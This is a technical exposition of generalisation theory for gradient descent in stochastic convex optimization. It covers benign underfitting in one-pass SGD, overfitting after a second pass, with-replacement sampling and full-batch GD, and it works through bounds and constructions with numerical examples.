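| Example | i₁ | i₂ | i₃ | i₄ | Loss on arrival | Loss after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | √3 η |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | √2 η |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | η |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses leave out the counters' tiny contributions. After the pass, all four coordinates equal −η. Each example had zero loss when it arrived, and later steps caused every increase. The training error of the last model is about 1.04η. On a fresh example, each of the four coordinates is on with probability 1/64, so the expected loss is about 0.06η.

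For larger n, the final loss on example s is η√(n − s), and the training error of the last model is about (2/3)η√n. In the running example, the training error is 0.67 for the last model and about 0.23 for the average of all models, while the test error is at most 0.0001. These training errors apply when the pattern exists, which has probability at least one half. They are calculated without the projection onto the unit ball, which can reduce them by a constant factor. Koren and colleagues prove a smaller lower bound of η(√n − 1)/40, or about 0.025 here, for the average of the last k models, for any k.

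In this example, the starting point w = 0 has zero training error and zero test error, which is practically optimal for both, but SGD moves away from it. So low test error doesn't require high training error here. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) contrasts this with a linear prediction problem where, under certain conditions, every linear predictor in the span of the data with low test error must have high training error. The geometry of that problem forces the underfitting, whereas in this example the underfitting depends on the path SGD takes.

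### Choosing the step size

A smaller step size makes SGD more stable and reduces this kind of underfitting, but SGD then makes less progress in a single pass. The worst-case excess training error is of order η√n + 1/(ηn), up to a cap set by the range of the loss. The trade-off in the running example is as follows:

| Step size | Instability, order η√n | Excess training error, order η√n + 1/(ηn) | Guarantee on excess risk |
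|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.051 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.500 |

The two middle columns leave out constants, so their values are useful only for comparing rows. The step size with the best guarantee on test error is the least stable of the three. Moving to η = 0.001 reduces the worst-case training error by a factor of about five but weakens the guarantee on test error by about the same factor.

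No choice of step size brings the worst-case training error of one pass below order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 here. Koren and colleagues use the stability rate of Bassily and colleagues to prove a matching upper bound for shuffled examples, with a step size of order n^(−3/4). Stability therefore gives a bound of the right order on the worst-case *training* error of one-pass SGD, though it doesn't explain the test error. Because the examples come in random order, an example that SGD hasn't yet reached in this pass is representative of the whole training set if leaving out any one example would change the model little.

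### From exponential to nearly linear dimension

The original construction requires at least 2^(4n log n) parameters, with the logarithm in base 2. That is about four billion for four examples, and a number with 160,001 digits for 10,000 examples. It needs this many because a given coordinate is on in all of the first n − 1 examples with probability only (1/(4n²))^(n−1), so such a coordinate is likely to exist only if there are a great many to choose from. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that benign underfitting never occurs at realistic sizes.

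Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the dimension to order n², up to logarithmic factors, by replacing the coordinates with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a space with dimension of order n has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, a fact Feldman (2016) had already used. However, a step along one of these directions slightly affects the others. To prevent these effects from building up, they use many separate copies of the space and let SGD take one main step in each. They also set aside about 2n² dimensions for storing the training examples. Each example goes to one of n² planes at random, which is enough planes to give all n examples a reasonable chance of landing in different ones.

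Their loss is also differentiable, so SGD has only one gradient to use at each point. In the original construction, SGD had to choose a particular subgradient when several were valid, and a real implementation might choose another. The gradient of the new loss must still change very quickly, because if a 1-Lipschitz loss had a smoothness constant β of at most 2/η (200 in the running example), the bound of Hardt and colleagues would limit the gap to 0.02.

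Vansover-Hager and colleagues then reduced the dimension to order n log n, using a construction in which SGD follows a simpler trajectory. Each example is a set of directions. During the first n/16 steps, SGD stays almost at the origin and only stores the examples. It then picks a direction that belongs to all of those examples and spends the rest of the pass moving towards it. The choice can't depend on the later examples, and any given direction belongs to an example with a probability of only order 1/n², so the chosen direction is very likely to be absent from all the later examples. The final model has a high loss on only a sixteenth of the training set, but this is enough for a training error of constant size. The construction has about 1,424 n log n parameters, which is still more than a hundred million for 10,000 examples.

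Little further improvement is possible. With d parameters and n examples, uniform convergence limits the gap between training and test error to order √(d/n) for all models at once, up to logarithmic factors. If d is much smaller than n, the gap must be small, however unstable SGD is. For 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the limit is of order 0.1. A gap that doesn't shrink as n grows therefore needs roughly as many parameters as examples.

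### What a large gap rules out

Koren and colleagues show that even weaker measures of stability, which average over random training sets, can be as large as the worst-case one. The earlier lower bound of Bassily and colleagues relied on one chosen pair of training sets, which left open whether the average was much smaller. On-average stability equals the expected gap, and for a suitable distribution that gap is of order η√n. The average distance between the learned parameter vectors is of the same order.

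Unusually, training error exceeds test error, so the generalisation gap and Δ are both negative. This means that replacing an example in the training set lowers the model's loss on that example. The table with four examples shows why. SGD chose i₂, i₃ and i₄ partly because they were on in example 1. If a different example had come first, SGD would have chosen other coordinates, and the loss on the original example 1 would probably have been close to zero.

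No proof that adds training error to a bound on the absolute gap can show that test error is low on this problem. For the average model in the running example, the training error and the absolute gap are each about 0.23, so even their exact values give a bound of 0.46 on test error. The true test error is at most 0.0001. A better estimate of stability can't improve the bound, because the calculation already uses the exact gap.

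The same objection applies to uniform convergence, even over a small set of models that depends on the data. Any such set has to contain the model that SGD returns, whose training and test error are far apart. Koren and colleagues also argue against attributing SGD's test error to an implicit preference for simple models that fit the data, since SGD doesn't fit the data here. These conclusions apply to explanations that must cover every convex Lipschitz problem. On a particular problem, especially one with few parameters or a smooth loss, the gap between training and test error may well be small and a stability bound useful.

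Adding a penalty to the loss doesn't solve the problem either. The exact minimiser of a penalised training error is stable, with a bound of 4L²/(λn), which is 0.04 in the running example if λ = 0.01. But one pass of SGD doesn't get close enough to that minimiser to benefit. Koren and colleagues consider one-pass SGD on a penalised version of their problem, with the standard step size for such losses, 1/(λt). The gap is of order 1/(λ√n), which is still of constant size for λ = 0.01. Reducing it to order 1/√n requires λ to be at least of order 1, and a penalty that strong can greatly increase the test error.

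### The gap is large on one side only

With convex losses, one-pass SGD can have a training error far above its test error, but not far below it. For η of order 1/√n, Koren and colleagues prove that

E ( F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) ) ≤ O(LD/√n).

The proof compares both errors with those of w⋆, which doesn't depend on the training set, so that its expected training error is F(w⋆). Therefore

E ( F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) ) = E ( F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ) + E ( F_S(w⋆) − F_S(ŵ) ).

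The first term on the right is the excess risk, which the online-to-batch argument bounds by LR/√n. The second term is largest when ŵ minimises the training error, so it is enough to show that no model has a much lower training error than w⋆.

For this, Koren and colleagues do use stability, though not the stability of SGD. Let w_λ be the minimiser of the training error with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², and w_S the minimiser without it. For a domain whose models have length at most D,

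F(w⋆) ≤ E F(w_λ) ≤ E F_S(w_λ) + 4L²/(λn) ≤ E F_S(w_S) + λD²/2 + 4L²/(λn).

The first inequality holds because no model has a lower test error than w⋆, the second follows from the stability of w_λ, and the third compares the penalised training errors of w_λ and w_S. With a suitable λ of order 1/√n, the expected training error of w⋆ exceeds the minimum by at most 4LD/√n. This bound is 0.08 in the running example. Adding the 0.01 from the first term shows that the expected test error of one-pass SGD exceeds its expected training error by at most 0.09.

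The result depends on each example's loss being convex. The online-to-batch proof needs only the average loss, which is the test error, to be convex. Under that weaker condition, Koren and colleagues construct a problem on which SGD's training error is lower than its test error by order η²n, which is again constant at the usual step size. The test error is still near the optimum, so this is benign *over*fitting.

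Even with the one-sided bound, the usual decomposition gives a loose bound on test error because it still includes the training error. An upper bound on test error needs only the signed gap, and the large gaps in these examples are all negative. But a proof that the gap is never positive would show only that the test error is at most the training error. For the average model in the running example, the training error is 0.23, more than 2,000 times the true test error.

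The proof is also circular as an explanation of low test error, because its first term is the excess risk, which the online-to-batch argument bounds before the proof uses the gap. Once SGD repeats examples, that argument no longer applies, so the proof no longer establishes the one-sided bound.

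## The second pass: the same algorithm overfits

During the first pass, the instability of SGD can greatly raise training error, but the online-to-batch argument keeps excess risk at order 1/√n. From the second pass on, instability can raise test error too. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that for every n of at least 24, every step size η and every number of passes K from 2 to n², there is a convex problem on which SGD has excess risk of at least order

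min{ η√T + 1/(ηT), 1 }

with probability at least one half. The losses are 4-Lipschitz, the domain is the unit ball, and the model has 512n + 1 parameters. The bound holds for any order of the examples in each pass, so reshuffling doesn't help. It also holds whichever subgradient SGD uses at a kink.

With η = 1/√n, the term η√T equals √K, so the bound is a constant from the end of the second pass.

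The term 1/(ηT) comes from a separate and simpler problem, where the loss slopes so gently that SGD can't reach the minimum in T steps. In the running example (n = 10,000 and η = 0.01), this term is only 0.005 after two passes, so the overfitting comes from the η√T term.

### A direction that every training example misses

The construction uses d = 256n coordinates. A *direction* is a selection of 7/16 of them, and any two directions share at most 5/16 of the d coordinates. This puts them at least 44 degrees apart, which is enough for the proof. More than 2ⁿ directions can satisfy this overlap limit.

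Each example is a random subset of the directions that includes each direction independently with probability 1/2. A given direction is therefore absent from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because there are more than 2ⁿ directions, at least one is absent from every example with probability above 0.63. Even with only eight directions for three examples, this probability is 1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66.

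The "one half" in the theorem comes from this step and is very conservative, since overfitting on this problem is almost certain. The set contains at least e^(0.99n) directions, so even for n = 24 the training examples miss more than a thousand of them on average.

### Moving towards the missed direction

The main part of the loss scores each direction by summing the model's values on the coordinates in that direction. The loss on an example is the highest score among the example's directions, or a fixed threshold if no score exceeds it.

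In suitable units, every coordinate starts at 5/7. Every direction then has a score of 7/16 × 5/7 = 5/16, as a fraction of d, which is exactly the threshold. Every loss is at its minimum, so SGD starts at a model that minimizes both training and test error.

Suppose all the training examples miss a direction u. SGD can then change the model in two stages:

1. It lowers the coordinates outside u from 5/7 to 0. The score of u stays the same, and no other score rises.
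2. It raises the coordinates in u from 5/7 to 1. The score of u rises to 7/16. Any other direction shares at most 5/16 of the coordinates with u, so its score is at most 5/16, which is still the threshold.

Only u ends up above the threshold, and no training example contains it, so the training error stays at its minimum throughout. But a fresh example contains u with probability 1/2, and the loss on such an example is now 7/5 of what it was.

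The main part of the loss is flat along this path, so a second term, the same for every example, has to produce the steps. This term is a maximum over blocks of coordinates, with a kink at the starting point, much like the function max(0, w₁, …, w_d) in the stability lower bound. Zero is a valid subgradient at the kink, so SGD may stay where it is, but it may also follow other valid subgradients that move a block of 768 coordinates at once. In the construction, SGD stays at the starting point for the whole first pass and moves towards u in the second.

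The proof for two passes is explicit enough to calculate the errors of the current model in the running example:

| Steps into the second pass | Training error | Test error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 1,875 (end of stage 1) | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 2,604 (halfway through stage 2) | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.013 |
| 3,333 (end of stage 2) | 0.128 | 0.153 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.153 | 0.026 |

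SGD stops moving a third of the way through the second pass because the gradient on every training example is zero again. The training error never shows the overfitting.

The generalisation gap here is positive, unlike in benign underfitting. It equals the excess risk, and the excess training error is zero, so the usual decomposition of excess risk is tight.

The kink is essential because the starting point minimises the loss on every example, up to an arbitrarily small correction, and SGD would never leave it if the losses were smooth.

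### How a gradient can depend on past examples

SGD can move towards u only if its updates depend on which direction the training examples missed. But each gradient depends only on the current model and the current example. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) solves this problem for full-batch gradient descent by recording the data in the model, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues adapt the method to SGD.

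The model gets one more parameter, x, and every possible example z gets a numerical code a(z). A small extra term in the loss, (γ/2)(x² − 2a(z)x), changes x at each step to

(1 − γη)x + γη a(z).

A simpler rule shows why x can record the examples seen. Suppose x starts at 0, each step replaces x by (x + a(z))/10, and the codes are single digits. After examples with codes 3, 1 and 4, x is 0.413, and its digits give the whole history in reverse order. Livni's rule shrinks earlier contributions much more slowly, so they overlap, but with γ and the codes chosen carefully, no two histories give the same x.

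The loss must now produce the right gradient for each value of x. There are finitely many possible examples, so SGD can reach only finitely many points in T steps. For each example, Livni lists all these points, together with the loss and the desired subgradient at each one. The maximum of the tangent planes these define is a new convex loss. It has a single gradient at every point where SGD takes a step, because any two histories that require different gradients also have different values of x. The construction therefore doesn't rely on SGD choosing an unlucky subgradient at a kink. The change raises the Lipschitz constant from 3 to 4 and alters the relevant losses by an arbitrarily small amount.

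The number of parameters is only linear in n, but one of them, x, must store more than n·2ⁿ bits. Each example is a subset of a set of more than 2ⁿ directions, so specifying one takes more than 2ⁿ bits, and x needs a different value for every possible sequence of n examples. Even for n = 24, the smallest size the theorem allows, x needs more than 400 million bits. For n = 10,000, the number of bits itself has more than 3,000 digits. No computer could run this version of the construction at that size, so it is a result about SGD in exact arithmetic.

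### Why this can't happen in the first pass

Halfway through the first pass, SGD could do the same by moving towards a direction that none of the examples so far contain. But the next example is new and contains that direction with probability 1/2. If it does, and the direction's score is above the threshold, the gradient on this example lowers the score. In the running example, one such step undoes about 250 of the steps that raised the score.

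Using rarer directions doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose each example contains a given direction with probability δ. SGD can then move towards it for about 1/δ steps before a new example containing it pushes the model back. With blocks of a suitable size, s uninterrupted steps raise the loss by order η√s on examples that contain the direction. Only a fraction δ of fresh examples contain it, so with s ≈ 1/δ the test error rises by order δ × η√(1/δ) = η√δ. This is at most order η, which the one-pass guarantee allows.

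Benign underfitting barely affects test error because it uses very rare directions, with δ of order 1/n². In the first pass, SGD cannot follow a direction without interruption if that direction is common in fresh examples. The second pass reuses the examples from the first, so SGD can follow a direction that is absent from all of them but present in half of all fresh examples.

### The upper bound comes from stability

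Vansover-Hager and colleagues also prove that excess risk can't be much worse than this. For the average of the models from K shuffled passes, the expected excess risk is at most

D²/(2ηT) + 10L²η√T + 12L²ηT/n + L²η/2.

The proof adds the uniform stability bound of Bassily and colleagues to a bound on the excess training error of shuffled SGD. Stability contributes 2 of the constant 10 in the second term and 4 of the constant 12 in the third. The rest comes from the training error, which for shuffled SGD can itself be of order η√T.

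This bound is uninformative for one pass at the usual step size, but from the end of the second pass the lower bound has the same form. Koren says that the first pass is in the "regret regime", his term for the online-to-batch argument, and that stability governs the later passes.

The two bounds match for up to about n passes. After that, the ηT/n term in the upper bound exceeds η√T, and the theorem's lower bound has no such term. Koren's slides also include ηT/n in the lower bound, but this doesn't change the bound's order for up to n passes.

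Could a smaller step size make two passes safe? If one chooses η to minimise η√T + 1/(ηT), the best value is T^(−3/4), and the worst-case excess risk is of order T^(−1/4). In the running example, leaving out constants:

| Passes | Best step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The best possible guarantee gets worse after the first pass and then slowly recovers, taking about n passes to return to order 1/√n. A small step size protects against overfitting, but SGD then makes too little progress in two passes.

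### A gap in the proof for 34 passes or more

Vansover-Hager and colleagues use a different proof for K ≥ 34. When T is much larger than n, moving each coordinate once no longer gives a change of order η√T, so they use a second term from Livni's paper that also compares blocks of coordinates. SGD repeatedly shifts value from later blocks to earlier ones, so the coordinates in u form a staircase. The number of SGD steps this takes grows with the cube of the number of blocks, which is why the theorem can cover up to n² passes.

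As printed, this proof has a gap. The term compares all pairs of blocks, including those with coordinates outside u, and these coordinates stay at 0. For example, if there are four coordinates and u consists of the second and fourth, the model after one step is (0, η, 0, 0), and the largest value in the term is w₂ − w₁ = η. The only valid subgradient now changes the first two coordinates, but in the proof, SGD next raises the fourth.

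The two-pass result doesn't depend on this step, and it extends to any larger number of passes at η = 1/√n because SGD in that construction stops moving once it reaches its final model. The gap matters for step sizes well below 1/√n, where the excess risk is claimed to keep growing with T. One way to recover the rate is to let the number of parameters grow in proportion to T instead of n, so that enough coordinates are always left to move. Determining whether order n parameters are enough for very long runs requires a corrected proof.

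### How large is the constant?

The summary accompanying the conference version, *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass SGD in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, uses the term "catastrophic overfitting". In the theory, this means that excess risk no longer shrinks as n grows, though it may still be small.

For two passes, the proof gives excess risk of at least min{η√T, 1}/(64√6), or about 0.0064 at the usual step size. Adding the parameter that records the data halves this to 0.0032, although only for convenience. For 34 passes or more, the printed constant is about 0.00004 before halving. For comparison, the losses in this problem can vary by up to LD = 8 over the domain.

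With L = 4 and η = 1/√n, the one-pass guarantee is 8.5/√n, which is 0.085 for 10,000 examples. The proved minimum for two passes is far below that. The table shows how many examples it takes before the lower bound after two or more passes exceeds the guarantee after one:

| Lower bound | Excess risk | Exceeds 8.5/√n from |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, average model, as proved | 0.0032 | 7.1 million examples |
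| Two passes, average model, calculated exactly | 0.0094 | 810,000 examples |
| Two passes, last model, calculated exactly | 0.026 | 110,000 examples |
| 34 passes or more, as printed | 0.00002 | 165 billion examples |

The exact values follow SGD step by step, without rounding down along the way and without the unnecessary halving.

These thresholds are for comparing worst-case guarantees. On the constructed problem, the second pass raises the risk at any size, because SGD has practically zero excess risk at the end of the first. The upper bound is equally loose in the other direction, because the constant in front of η√T is 160 when L = 4. The bounds match only in how they depend on η and T.

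### What a worst case leaves out

For a given step size and number of passes, the theorem provides a problem on which SGD fails. The problem's loss function depends on both settings and on which models SGD averages for its output. A practitioner instead tries several step sizes on one problem, and the theorem doesn't show that all of them would fail there. Someone who checks the model on held-out data after each pass would also notice the rise in test error and could go back to the model from the end of the first pass.

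The theorem also requires SGD to start at exactly 0, so it doesn't cover a random start. The loss has the right gradients only at points that SGD can reach from 0.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues acknowledge in the conference summary that training with several passes often appears to succeed in practice, and conclude that explaining this will take new theoretical tools. Their result shows that convexity, a bounded domain and Lipschitz losses do not guarantee that a second pass will avoid overfitting, so any proof that it does must use some other property of the data, the loss or the model.

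### When in the second pass does overfitting begin?

Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave this question open, since their bounds apply only from the end of the second pass.

Their construction partly answers this for the last model. With larger blocks, SGD can complete both stages in s steps, and the excess risk is then about η√s/16 as long as η√s is at most 1. Each step also moves the model by at most ηL, so s steps can raise the test error by at most L²ηs. The worst-case rise early in the second pass is therefore between order η√s and order ηs. After 100 steps in the running example, these are 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants, so the bounds are far apart. But overfitting can clearly start within the first few steps of the second pass.

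### Problems where training and test error stay close

Another open question is whether the second pass can do similar damage where uniform convergence holds, as in linear prediction with a Lipschitz loss and a bound on the length of the parameter vector.

The construction with the missed direction can't work in that setting, because it combines minimal training error with high test error. If a second pass did lead to high test error for a linear predictor, the training error would have to be high too. The general bounds for shuffled SGD don't exclude this, since they allow an excess training error of order η√n even after several passes. But people don't usually call a failure to fit the training data overfitting.

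### Later results for smooth losses

Two papers from 2026 add upper bounds for smooth losses, a case Vansover-Hager and colleagues also left open. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies two versions of SGD with momentum, in which each update also depends on the previous ones. For smooth convex losses, the excess risk of the average model stays at order √(F(w⋆)/n) over arbitrarily many passes if the lowest available test error F(w⋆) is at least 1/n. The step size must shrink in proportion to 1/K, as for plain SGD. The bound improves on 1/√n when some model has very low test error.

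*On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) considers SGD that multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix. It assumes the loss has some curvature in every direction and uses step sizes that eventually fall as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. Its bound on excess risk then approaches a limit of order 1/n as training continues. The proof uses on-average stability and allows for repeated examples.

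In both results, the step size gets smaller as training gets longer. The bound of Hardt and colleagues permits slow growth at a fixed step size, but neither result settles whether that growth ever occurs on a bounded domain.

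## Sampling with replacement: unstable parameters, small generalisation gap

With shuffled passes, every example is new during the first pass and none is new afterwards. With-replacement SGD mixes new and repeated examples from early on. After n draws from a training set of n examples, about 37% of the set is still unused.

Neither of the earlier arguments covers this case. The online-to-batch proof fails as soon as an example repeats, and at the usual step size the stability bound is vacuous after n steps. However, Koren and colleagues proved that with-replacement SGD still reaches the optimal order of test error in n steps. With η = D/(L√n), a weighted average w̄ of the models satisfies

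E F(w̄) − F(w⋆) ≤ 10LD/√n.

The weight of the model w_t is proportional to n − t + 1, so models from the first half of the run receive three quarters of the total weight. For n = 10,000 and L = 1 in the unit ball, where D = 2, the bound is 0.2. The one-pass guarantee of LD/√n is 0.02, so the two have the same order in n but differ by a factor of ten.

### Counting the examples that are still new

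Suppose SGD has drawn m different examples before step t. The next draw z_t is new with probability 1 − m/n. Otherwise it is one of the m earlier examples, each equally likely. Let F_m(w) be the average loss of w on those m examples. The expected difference between the loss of w_t and the loss of w⋆ on the next draw is then

(1 − m/n)(F(w_t) − F(w⋆)) + (m/n)(F_m(w_t) − F_m(w⋆)).

The test error appears in the first term because a new example is independent of w_t.

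The algebraic half of the online-to-batch proof still applies, since it holds for any sequence of examples. At this step size, it bounds the *regret*, the sum of f(w_t, z_t) − f(w⋆, z_t) over all steps, by LD√n.

Small regret alone doesn't guarantee low test error, because SGD might do much worse than w⋆ on new examples and much better on repeated ones, and the two would cancel in the sum. The proof needs a limit on how far any model can beat w⋆ on m examples. The lemma behind the one-sided bound for one-pass SGD provides this limit, however unstable SGD is. It shows that, on average, the training error of w⋆ on m examples exceeds the minimum by at most 4LD/√m.

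Repeated examples make up a share m/n of the draws, so at each step they can hide at most (m/n) × 4LD/√m = 4LD√m/n of excess test error. Now fix the positions that SGD draws, so that m is a fixed number and the m examples are independent. Rearranging gives

(1 − m/n) E(F(w_t) − F(w⋆)) ≤ E(f(w_t, z_t) − f(w⋆, z_t)) + 4LD√m/n.

Halfway through training in the running example, SGD has drawn about 3,935 different examples. The next draw is new with probability 0.61, and the repeats can hide an excess of at most 0.05.

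Since m is at most t − 1, the factor on the left is at least (n − t + 1)/n, which is where the weights in w̄ come from. Summing the n inequalities and dividing by the total weight, (n + 1)/2, bounds the contribution of the regret by 2LD/√n and that of the repeats by 8LD/√n.

The printed proof treats the t − 1 earlier draws as if they were all different and omits a factor of n from the regret. Neither slip changes the result.

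The stability bounds lack the factor 1 − m/n, which measures how much of the data is still new. Under sampling with replacement, this factor falls gradually. For shuffled passes, the corresponding factor is 1 throughout the first pass and 0 from the start of the second. From then on, the inequality has zero on the left and no longer limits the test error, which is consistent with the sudden overfitting in the second pass.

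### Repeats keep the training error low

Unlike one-pass SGD, with-replacement SGD can't have low test error and high training error on the same problem, because it draws each example at random from the full training set, independently of earlier draws. The online-to-batch argument therefore applies to the training error, and Koren and colleagues show that the training error of w̄ exceeds the minimum by at most 4LD/√n on average.

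In the benign underfitting construction, the lowered coordinates stay low because SGD never revisits the examples that penalise them. When SGD samples with replacement, it draws these examples again, and the gradient of their penalty raises the coordinates.

With both errors near their minimum, the gap between them has to be small. Koren and colleagues state that its absolute value is of order 1/√n. Keeping track of the sign gives

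−4LD/√n ≤ E(F(w̄) − F_S(w̄)) ≤ 14LD/√n.

The lower limit on the gap comes from the bound on training error. The upper limit adds the excess test error, at most 10LD/√n, to the 4LD/√n by which some model might beat w⋆ on the training set. In the running example, the gap is between −0.08 and 0.28. These constants are loose, but both limits shrink as n grows, whereas the worst-case gap of one-pass SGD doesn't.

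### The parameters move but the loss hardly changes

The learned parameters are no more stable than before. Bassily and colleagues bound the expected distance between two with-replacement runs on neighbouring training sets by

min{1, T/n} · 4η√T + 4ηT/n,

for L = 1, and prove a lower bound of the same order. The factor T/n reflects the chance that SGD has drawn the replaced example at all. After 1,000 draws in the running example, with η = 0.01, the bound is about 0.13. After 10,000 draws it is about 4, which is vacuous in a ball of diameter 2.

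Koren and colleagues use a problem with at least 2^(3n) coordinates to show that such large distances can be typical, rather than limited to specially chosen training sets. In each example, a fair coin flip decides whether each coordinate is on or off. The loss is the largest coordinate of w plus a tiny linear term. At each SGD step, the linear term slightly raises the coordinates that are off in the current example and lowers those that are on. The largest coordinate is therefore always one that has been off in every example so far, and SGD lowers the first such coordinate by η.

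When one example is replaced, the two runs are identical until SGD first draws it. After that, each coordinate that one run lowers has probability 1/2 of being on in the other run's version of the example, in which case the other run never lowers it. The final models therefore differ by η in a number of coordinates proportional to n, so the distance between them is of order η√n. In the running example, the expected distance is at least about 0.46 for the last model and 0.10 for the weighted average, including the 37% of runs in which SGD never draws the replaced example and the distance is zero.

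The two models nevertheless have practically the same loss on every example, because the parameters have moved in directions where the loss is flat. Each model's largest coordinate is close to zero, since so many coordinates remain untouched, and the linear term is negligible.

On its own, this example would show only that such directions exist. The bound on the gap is more general, since it covers every convex Lipschitz problem. On-average loss stability equals the expected gap, so for with-replacement SGD it is always of order 1/√n at this step size, however far the parameters move. The worst cases after n steps, with η of order 1/√n, compare as follows:

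| | One pass | n draws with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Argument stability, worst case | constant | constant |
| Argument stability, on average | constant | constant |
| On-average loss stability (equal to the gap) | constant | 1/√n |
| Excess risk | 1/√n | 1/√n |

"Constant" means the quantity doesn't shrink as n grows. Koren and colleagues describe with-replacement SGD as "not even stable on-average". This is true of its parameters but can't be true of its loss, because the generalisation gap would then be large too.

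A stability measure is therefore informative here only if it averages over training sets and uses the change in loss rather than the change in parameters.

The proof bounds the test error and the training error separately, and the small on-average loss stability follows by subtraction, so this stability doesn't explain the low test error.

### After every example has come up

The protection from new examples eventually runs out. Vansover-Hager and colleagues consider T = Kn log n draws, with K between 2 and n. For any step size, they construct a problem on which with-replacement SGD has excess risk of at least order

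min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}

with probability at least 1/4. The rate and the construction are the same as for shuffled passes, except that SGD now stays at its starting point until it has drawn every training example.

The factor log n comes from the *coupon collector's problem*, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see all of n items. The last few items take a long time to appear. With 10,000 examples, about 3,679 are still unseen after 10,000 draws and 498 after 30,000, and the expected number falls to one only after about 92,000. Vansover-Hager and colleagues put the probability of having seen every item after n log n draws at one half. With natural logarithms it is closer to 0.37, but another 0.37n draws raise it to one half, so the n log n rate is unchanged.

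For K of 34 or more, the proof uses the same argument as the proof for 34 or more shuffled passes and has the same gap in its reasoning. The result for smaller K doesn't depend on that argument.

The theorem covers the last model and plain averages of the final models, but not the weighted average from the positive result. Giving early models more weight would reduce the overfitting but not eliminate it. If the weights fall linearly over 2n log n steps, the average's excess risk on this problem is about a seventh of the last model's, which is still a constant.

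Training error remains low throughout. For L = 1 and η = 0.01, the average model's training error after 2n log n draws, about 184,000, exceeds the minimum by at most 0.0053 in expectation, so any large excess risk at that point must come with a large positive generalisation gap. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add the uniform stability bound to a training-error bound like this one and obtain an upper bound on excess risk of order η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. This matches the lower bound for up to about n² steps. So once SGD has seen all the data, uniform stability again gives the correct worst-case order of the test error.

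### Between n and 2n log n draws

The two theorems leave a range of training lengths uncovered. Part of it can be filled by counting new examples for longer. After cn draws, a share of about e^(−c) of the training set is still unseen. Dividing the earlier inequality by this share bounds the excess risk of the plain average of all models by roughly

e^c ( R²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 + 4LD/√n ),

where R is the distance from the starting point to w⋆. In the running example, with R = 1 and η = 0.01, this gives:

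| Draws | Expected unseen examples | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 1,353 | 0.65 |
| 30,000 | 498 | 1.7 |
| 40,000 | 183 | vacuous |

For any fixed c, the excess risk is still of order 1/√n. Making 2n or 3n draws therefore worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor, whereas a second shuffled pass can ruin the test error. The bound stops shrinking with n at about ½ n log n draws, so the main uncertainty is between ½ n log n and 2n log n draws.

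The construction with the missed direction gives a rough lower estimate of how much the test error can rise, though only for the last model. When a share e^(−c) of the data is unseen, SGD can take about e^c steps towards a missed direction before a new example is likely to interrupt it, which can raise the test error by order ηe^(c/2). With η = 1/√n, the rise is of order n^(−1/4) after ½ n log n draws and reaches a constant only near n log n draws.

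The upper estimate grows like e^c and the lower one like e^(c/2), and they apply to different outputs of SGD. It is not known which is closer to the true worst case, or whether averaging the models delays the overfitting.

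## Full-batch gradient descent: a case where instability does mean bad test error

One-pass and with-replacement SGD can reach low test error despite their instability because they keep using new examples. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) doesn't have this protection. Each step uses the average gradient over the whole training set:

w_{t+1} = Π( w_t − (η/n) Σᵢ g_{t,i} ),

where g_{t,i} is a subgradient of the loss on example i at w_t.

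The online-to-batch argument covers only the first of these steps. The starting point doesn't depend on the data, so the first average gradient is an unbiased estimate of a subgradient of the test error. But w₁ depends on all n examples, so the later steps have no new examples to use. With a single step, the argument guarantees an excess risk of at most LR, which the starting point already satisfies.

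Replacing one example changes the average gradient at a given point by at most 2L/n, but averaging doesn't remove a kink that all the examples' losses share, so GD need not be more stable than SGD. Bassily and colleagues bound the distance between two GD runs on neighbouring training sets by 4L(η√T + ηT/n) and prove a lower bound of the same order. In the running example (n = 10,000, η = 0.01), the upper bound after 10,000 steps is 4.04, as vacuous as the one for one-pass SGD.

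### From unstable parameters to high test error

As with SGD, the example used to prove the stability lower bound shows instability but no overfitting. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, were the first to construct a problem on which GD's instability leads to high test error.

They start from the counterexample to uniform convergence, which penalizes coordinates that are randomly switched on in each example. Call a coordinate *bad* if it is off in every training example. Moving along a bad coordinate does not increase the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all fresh examples. To make GD move, they add the function max(0, w₁, …, w_d), whose kink separates models in the stability lower bound.

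The loss also needs a tiny linear term that singles out the bad coordinates. Without it, the maximum would lower coordinates of every kind, and the penalty would push most of them back. In a simplified version of the construction, the term's slope is −1 on a coordinate that is off in the example and n on one that is on. With three training examples (n = 3), the average slope is −1 for a bad coordinate and at least (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 for any other. The first step of GD therefore makes only the bad coordinates positive, and each later step lowers one of them by η.

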